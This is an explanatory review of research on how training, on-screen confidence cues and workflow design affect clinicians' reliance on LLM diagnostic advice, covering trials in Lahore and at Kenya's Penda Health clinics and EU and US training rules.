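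Adding an untrained group of the same size would not have settled whether training reduces the loss. The confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so the difference between the two groups' losses would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. A trial with 88 physicians could easily have missed a reduction of a third, from 21 points to 14.

The average loss also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half the recommendations in the second group contained errors, and the rate in practice may differ. If a chatbot were wrong in 5% of cases and physicians lost 28 points on each, the average loss would be only 1.4 points. But physicians who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so they could lose more on each wrong case than physicians did in this study. Real errors are also likely to cluster in unusual or difficult cases, where physicians are least able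 to correct them.

### Students who heard about AI's limits first

Medical students have less knowledge than trained doctors to check an AI's answer against. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* found that wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of X-ray readings by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points among all participants. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and students who had been told nothing about the AI in advance. The students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and the most likely to reject it when it was right.

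*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) tried a short lesson with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started hospital placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, used a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

| Accuracy after using the chatbot | Students | Share |
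|---|---|---|
| Improved | 65 | 35% |
| Unchanged | 94 | 51% |
| Worsened | 26 | 14% |

Overall, the students did better after using the chatbot, and those with the lowest initial scores gained most. Some of the low scorers had probably been careless or unlucky and would have done better on any second attempt, even without the chatbot. A comparison group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot would have shown how much of the gain this explains.

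Both the students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias.

The ratings are only indirect evidence of whether students could tell good influence from bad. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot and reported a strong influence was answering accurately, whether or not the change was a mistake. To test this directly, the exercise would need to ask students how likely each change was to be correct. If they were as confident in their harmful changes as in their helpful ones, that would be much stronger evidence that they couldn't tell the difference.

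After hearing the lecture, 26 students still finished with worse answers. Every student heard it, so the exercise cannot show whether more would have done worse without it. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such teaching with case practice and a teacher-led discussion. The discussion may be the most useful part, because students whose rankings worsened would otherwise leave without knowing it.

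Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, describes another student experiment, a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior students less accurate and correct explanations gave no significant benefit. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that this trial resembled an artificial test. They suggest that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge. Hayden's students may have gained more partly because they had to commit to a ranking before they saw any AI output, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

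### A traffic light beside the advice

Clinicians have to remember what a lecture or course taught them. Qazi's team next tried putting a warning on the screen, beside the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, describes a trial with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again inserted errors into three. The recommendations were written in advance, so skill at prompting made no difference.

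Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of that recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 supplied the ratings. Only the first two were independent of ChatGPT, which gave the advice. Each model produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the three scores. According to the trial's registration, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant that all three scores were 100%.

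Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, perhaps half the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial. But the cues might also have made physicians more willing to accept the good advice. The average score doesn't separate these two effects or show which cue mattered. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it could make physicians more careful in general but could not help them identify which recommendations to doubt.

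The following invented ratings show how the light works, supposing that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%.

| Recommendation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and all three models detect it | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | Red |
| Wrong, and only one detects it | 60 | 100 | 100 | 87 | Orange |
| Wrong, and none detects it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Green |
| Right, but the disease is unusual | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 | Red |

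In the second row, averaging the ratings hid a useful warning. Showing the lowest rating instead would have turned the light red, but this approach would also produce more false alarms. Orange is a weak signal in any case, because it covers everything from slight doubt to near certainty.

The last row matters because doctors also reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* reports that when AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. A warning light that is often red for correct advice could worsen results further. Hospitals would therefore need to know how often doctors with the light reject correct advice, as well as how often they catch errors.

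### When the checking models share the error

The case in the third row of the table is the most dangerous, because a green light makes wrong advice more convincing than it would be with no light. The trial's designers partly foresaw this and kept standard safety warnings on the screen even when the light was green. How often wrong advice gets a green light depends on whether different models make the same mistakes.

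Suppose ChatGPT gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and two other models each fail to detect 20 of those errors. If their failures are unrelated, only about 4 errors will get past both models. If they fail on the same cases, all 20 will get past both, and the second model will catch no errors that the first missed.

The argument for relying on agreement is that separately trained models should have somewhat different weaknesses. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), on diagnosis from medical images, concludes that agreement between such models can be a strong sign of trustworthiness. But other evidence suggests that their weaknesses overlap a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 a perfect match), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically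 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so replacing the three raters with more accurate ones might not make them more independent.

A medical experiment suggests the same thing, though those earlier studies were not about diagnosis. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar describe cases in which one vivid detail suggests a less likely disease. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the expected answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. The altered version adds that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria.

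| Chose the diagnosis suggested by the detail | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 47 clinicians and medical students | 2.0% | 27.8% |
| 22 LLMs | 1.4% | 84.9% |

Every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the clinicians did. The rates were 57% for Claude Opus 4.8, 54% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A traffic light based on these three models could easily turn green for the wrong answer. However, the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates might be lower in normal use. The malaria example is also debatable, because a doctor should test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even if a common virus is more likely.

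The traffic light trial probably made errors easier for the raters to detect than they would be in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was checking statements it might never have generated, and could have detected them because they differed from the answer it would have given. The same model is more likely to approve a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and similar models may be too. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's real mistakes and count how many got a red light.

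Developers might also improve the cue by looking for evidence against an answer instead of counting how often the model repeats it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a small model each medical exam question eight times. It gave the same answer every time on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. The researchers then had the software search for documents that contradicted the answer and ask the question again. The model abandoned 14% to 27% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3% to 6% of its right ones, so most of the wrong answers remained.

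Physicians could also compare the models' reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same clinical answer 81% of the time, but only about 9% of the medical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. A physician who sees three models agree might therefore wrongly assume that they cited the same evidence. Different reasons could mean that several findings support the diagnosis, or that each model justified its answer afterwards, so the physician would have to read the reasons to find out.

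### The order and form of the advice

Hospitals can also change when the AI's advice appears. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred to AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This supports the common recommendation that clinicians should decide before seeing it.

But deferring to an accurate tool can improve a doctor's results. *From Tool to Teammate* tested whether 70 American clinicians did better when they consulted an AI before or after giving their own answers. The AI, a customised GPT-4, could compare its diagnosis with theirs and comment on each disagreement. Clinicians who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that may be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that the second group had scored before seeing the AI's advice.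 Consulting the AI first led to scores about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI scored around 90% on its own and its advice contained no planted errors, so the trial cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. With a very good tool, deciding before seeing its advice might reduce accuracy slightly but protect better against its mistakes. To judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how often the tool is wrong and how serious its errors are.

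Having the doctor answer first created a different problem in this trial. The clinicians pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they had often influenced it. The chatbot could therefore repeat a doctor's mistake and appear to confirm it independently. A simple remedy is for doctors to write down their own answer but not share it with the chatbot until it has given its diagnosis.

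The form of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases. Some radiologists received no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher among those who saw the step-by-step reasoning than among those with no AI help.

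Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it headed a list of alternatives, compared with 25% to 31% when it appeared alone and 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of the errors may have been harder to spot. When the researchers looked only at cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage. The result is a good reason to test a display before assuming that it encourages broader or more careful thought, but it is not enough to show which format to use.

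### Whether support can replace the tutorial

Patel argues that automation bias is not an education problem, because training teaches physicians to verify an answer but does not ensure that they will. The 44-physician trial fits this argument, as does the earlier experiment in which people wrote accurate lessons about an AI and then ignored them. A cue on the screen doesn't depend on memory, and it can direct the physician's effort to the cases that need it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly warns against assuming that people will review AI output consistently.

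The opposing view is that training and workflow work together. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and pause when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI may help doctors more when it comes with training or is part of a collaborative workflow.

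The second view seems more likely to be right, although the evidence for it is thin. Everyone in the traffic-light trial had taken AI training, so its 7.6-point benefit from cues applies to trained physicians. Untrained physicians might benefit more, because they have more to learn from a warning, or less, because they don't know how to investigate one. A red light means the advice may be wrong, but the physician still has to find the error, such as a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis. If the light is green and the advice is wrong, she has only her own judgement to catch the error.

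Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning physicians to training or no training, and within each group to cues or no cues. This would show whether cues alone do as well as training alone, and whether the two together do better than either. Judging by the precision of the traffic-light trial, researchers would need about 450 physicians to measure, to within 5 points, how much training changes the benefit of the cues.

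In the meantime, a hospital that installs such a light is giving its clinicians a second AI tool that also makes errors, so they need a lesson on it too. The lesson should explain who or what produces the rating, including whether the advising chatbot is one of the raters, and state what share of the chatbot's real mistakes turned the light red. At least one practice case should pair a green light with wrong advice, so that clinicians see this error before it occurs with a patient.

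## Training in working clinics and what the rules require, 2025 and 2026

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an LLM tool with real patients since February 2024. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present after three years of study and a supervised internship. Researchers have studied the tool four times, so Penda is the best-documented case of clinicians learning to use a chatbot's advice during ordinary work.

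The current version of the tool, AI Consult, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. She then sees a green tick (no concern), a yellow bell that she can open, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues. She doesn't have to act on any of them. These signals rate the clinician's own work, whereas the light in the Lahore trial rated ChatGPT's advice.

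### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, all of a clinician's patients belong to the same group, so she can't apply what she learns from the tool to comparison patients of her own.

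Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six family physicians then judged which patients had a treatment failure, such as a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, or a missed diagnosis. They found treatment failures in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the AI group had slightly more of them before adjustment. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. For example, the busiest clinic contributed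 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

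The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. In at least 521 of the other 716, clinicians had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Since the advice was usually good, the main problem was probably under-reliance, as it was among the German dermatologists.

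The trial provides little evidence about training. The article describes no teaching about the tool, and Penda added no incentives to use it. But many participants already knew it well. Enrolment began four days after an earlier Penda study ended. In that study, 57 clinicians had used AI Consult, with coaching for most of the time. Any of them assigned to the comparison group in the new trial would have brought habits learned from the tool, which would make the two groups more alike.

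### A month of training, then seven weeks of coaching

The earlier study is more informative about training, because Penda changed its approach partway through. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda chose at random who got the tool. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

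During February 2025, clinicians had initial training on the tool but no follow-up. Penda then noticed that they were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. The tool ran silently for those colleagues, recording alerts without showing them, which made the comparison possible. From March, Penda gave each clinic a champion, a well-regarded colleague who showed others how to use the tool. Champions and branch managers explained its strengths and limitations and coached people individually. Managers also told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

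| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, initial training only | Reduction with the tool, coaching added |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The larger reductions in the second period, which Korom and colleagues take as evidence for coaching, are weaker evidence than they appear. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the change in history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis. The result for tests moved slightly the other way.

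Penda was also repairing the tool during the first month. It had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some alerts called for tests that the clinics didn't have. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and the team rewrote the model's instructions. The share of negative ratings from clinicians fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%. Clinicians also had more practice by March, so the improvement could have come from the coaching, the repairs, the practice or all of these.

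One infant's death shows how much the repairs could matter. The infant came to a clinic early in the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible. Training could not have helped if the alerts never appeared on the screen.

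Penda could have separated the coaching from the rest by starting it at half the clinics, chosen at random, a month before the others.

### What the coaching rewarded

At the start, clinicians in both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert. By the end, the figure was 20% among those who could see the alerts and 40% among the rest. The share of visits that initially set off a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. This is probably partly because they became better clinicians and partly because they learned what the software checks for in a note, since their notes also grew longer.

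The measure Penda used for coaching is flawed because a clinician who correctly rejects a wrong alert leaves the visit red and drops in the ranking. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits left red were leaving none, which is reassuring only if the alerts are almost always right.

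The teaching also encouraged clinicians to act on alerts. In Penda's regular education sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. This made sense because clinicians were ignoring good advice and Penda had checked that its alerts were generally sound. But these success stories, like the error-free practice cases in the Dratsch experiment, gave clinicians no practice in spotting a bad alert. Penda could easily have added a few wrong alerts to the sessions and counted justified rejections as successes.

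Some of the coaching was about when to write notes rather than about AI errors. Some clinicians were used to writing up their notes later, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicines, so the tool's advice could arrive too late to use. Coaches taught them to type during the visit.

### Clinicians who had heard that the tool makes mistakes

Clinicians had to press a button to open Penda's first version of AI Consult, and everyone received an orientation on how to use it and on its limitations, including that it could make errors. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. The physicians judged that 115 of its responses contained potentially harmful advice, which clinicians had fully or partly adopted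 in 67 cases (58%). In 547 visits, the clinician's own first notes raised a safety concern, and the tool removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of these (22%).

This comparison is not quite fair, so it is weak evidence that clinicians preferred the bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that in most of them the tool had failed to object to something, for instance by endorsing an unsuitable treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that kind of harmful advice by changing nothing, but had to revise the plan to benefit from good advice.

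All the clinicians had the orientation, so its effect is unknown, but a general warning that the tool can be wrong did not prevent these errors. Training could include specific examples from the review, which clinicians can remember and use to spot similar errors. For instance, the model read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

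### Time, turnover and new versions

A clinical officer at Penda told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time for lessons. A one-hour lesson for about 100 clinicians takes about 100 clinician hours, and a 20-hour course like the one in Lahore would take about 2,000, roughly a year's work for one full-time clinician. Penda used education sessions it already held and had colleagues coach one another, which probably kept the extra time down.

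Fitting a lesson into existing routines may also make it more useful. Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, interviewed 15 people about using AI to check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays in a British hospital. They argue for treating the AI as part of the safety checks that staff already make, rather than as something separate to verify. A nurse or doctor could then learn about the tool's mistakes while learning to check a tube.

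Staff turnover is harder to manage. Some clinicians whom Penda had assigned to groups for the 2025 study left before it began. In the trial that followed, 570 visits involved clinical officers who had not enrolled in it, and another 306 involved more than one officer, often because of shift changes. A clinic that trains everyone on one day in January will likewise have patients seeing staff who missed the lesson. New staff need the lesson before their first shift with the tool, so somebody has to keep the material ready and record who has completed it.

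Whoever provides the training also has to keep it current, because a lesson can become wrong when the tool changes. In its first year, Penda's tool went from a button with a choice of prompts to automatic alerts, which made lessons on when to press the button and which prompt to choose useless. Penda then changed the alert thresholds within weeks of launching the new version. Its clinical quality and IT teams made these changes, so they were well placed to explain them. A small clinic that buys a finished product has no such team and may not hear about an update.

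Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, recommend continuing training and support instead of a single event. They studied the button version through usage records and interviews with staff, one of whom recalled more than three training sessions before the launch. Even so, clinicians used the tool in only 4% of visits at first, though this rose to 47% over eight months. Interviewees said they grew to trust the tool because of continued training, peer support and improvements to the tool. As in the later study, nobody can say how much each contributed, and the rise in use does not show that clinicians used the tool better.

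### What European law requires

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the training was largely Penda's own choice. In the European Union, the AI Act contains two sets of duties that relate to training.

The article on AI literacy covers organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work, including a hospital whose doctors use a general chatbot. The version first adopted, which applied from February 2025, required these organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations had to consider what staff already knew and the setting in which they would use the system. The article did not set a syllabus, a number of hours or a test.

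In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace this with a requirement that it and national governments encourage such measures. The law firm Cooley reports that the resulting amendments to the Act, often called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another firm, lists AI literacy among the provisions that changed. Lewis Silkin (2026) advises organisations to document their literacy measures "in a proportionate way". A hospital that wrote its training policy in 2025 should check it against the amended article and keep a record of what it teaches.

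The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and most AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Hospitals using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

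This list would make a reasonable outline for a tutorial, and it includes automation bias. But awareness of the bias is a weak requirement, given how the trained physicians in Lahore performed with flawed advice. The Act does not specify how a hospital should establish that someone is competent, and it does not require practice on wrong outputs.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, so the Act does not yet oblige a hospital to appoint trained overseers for its X-ray tool. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

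### American guidance and device rules

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends general AI literacy and training for each person's role that covers the limits of the tools they use. The guidance is voluntary and sets no test. *Healthcare Providers’ Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption*, a 2026 survey of American clinicians, found that formal training in generative AI remained limited.

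The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can go further, because it sets conditions that a manufacturer must meet to sell a given type of device. The labelling of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images must describe the intended users, their training in how to read images with the device, and situations in which the device may fail. The manufacturer of software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina must supply a training programme on taking good photographs and test how the programme affects users' performance. Such conditions do not apply to some decision support software, because US law does not treat it as a device if clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves.

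| Text | Does it specify what to teach? | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU article on AI literacy, as first adopted | No | No |
| EU rules on overseeing high-risk systems (from 2027 and 2028) | In outline, including limits and automation bias | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (voluntary) | In outline, by role and tool | No |
| FDA conditions for image-marking software | Yes, how to read images with the device | Not of the training |
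| FDA conditions for retinal diagnosis software | Yes, how to take and process photographs | Yes, of the programme's effect on users |

Only the rule on retinal software requires evidence that the training works. It is a narrow precedent because the people it covers operate a camera and don't have to decide whether to believe the software. A similar rule for decision support would require a manufacturer to show that clinicians who took its tutorial rejected more of the tool's wrong advice than clinicians who didn't, without rejecting more of its correct advice.
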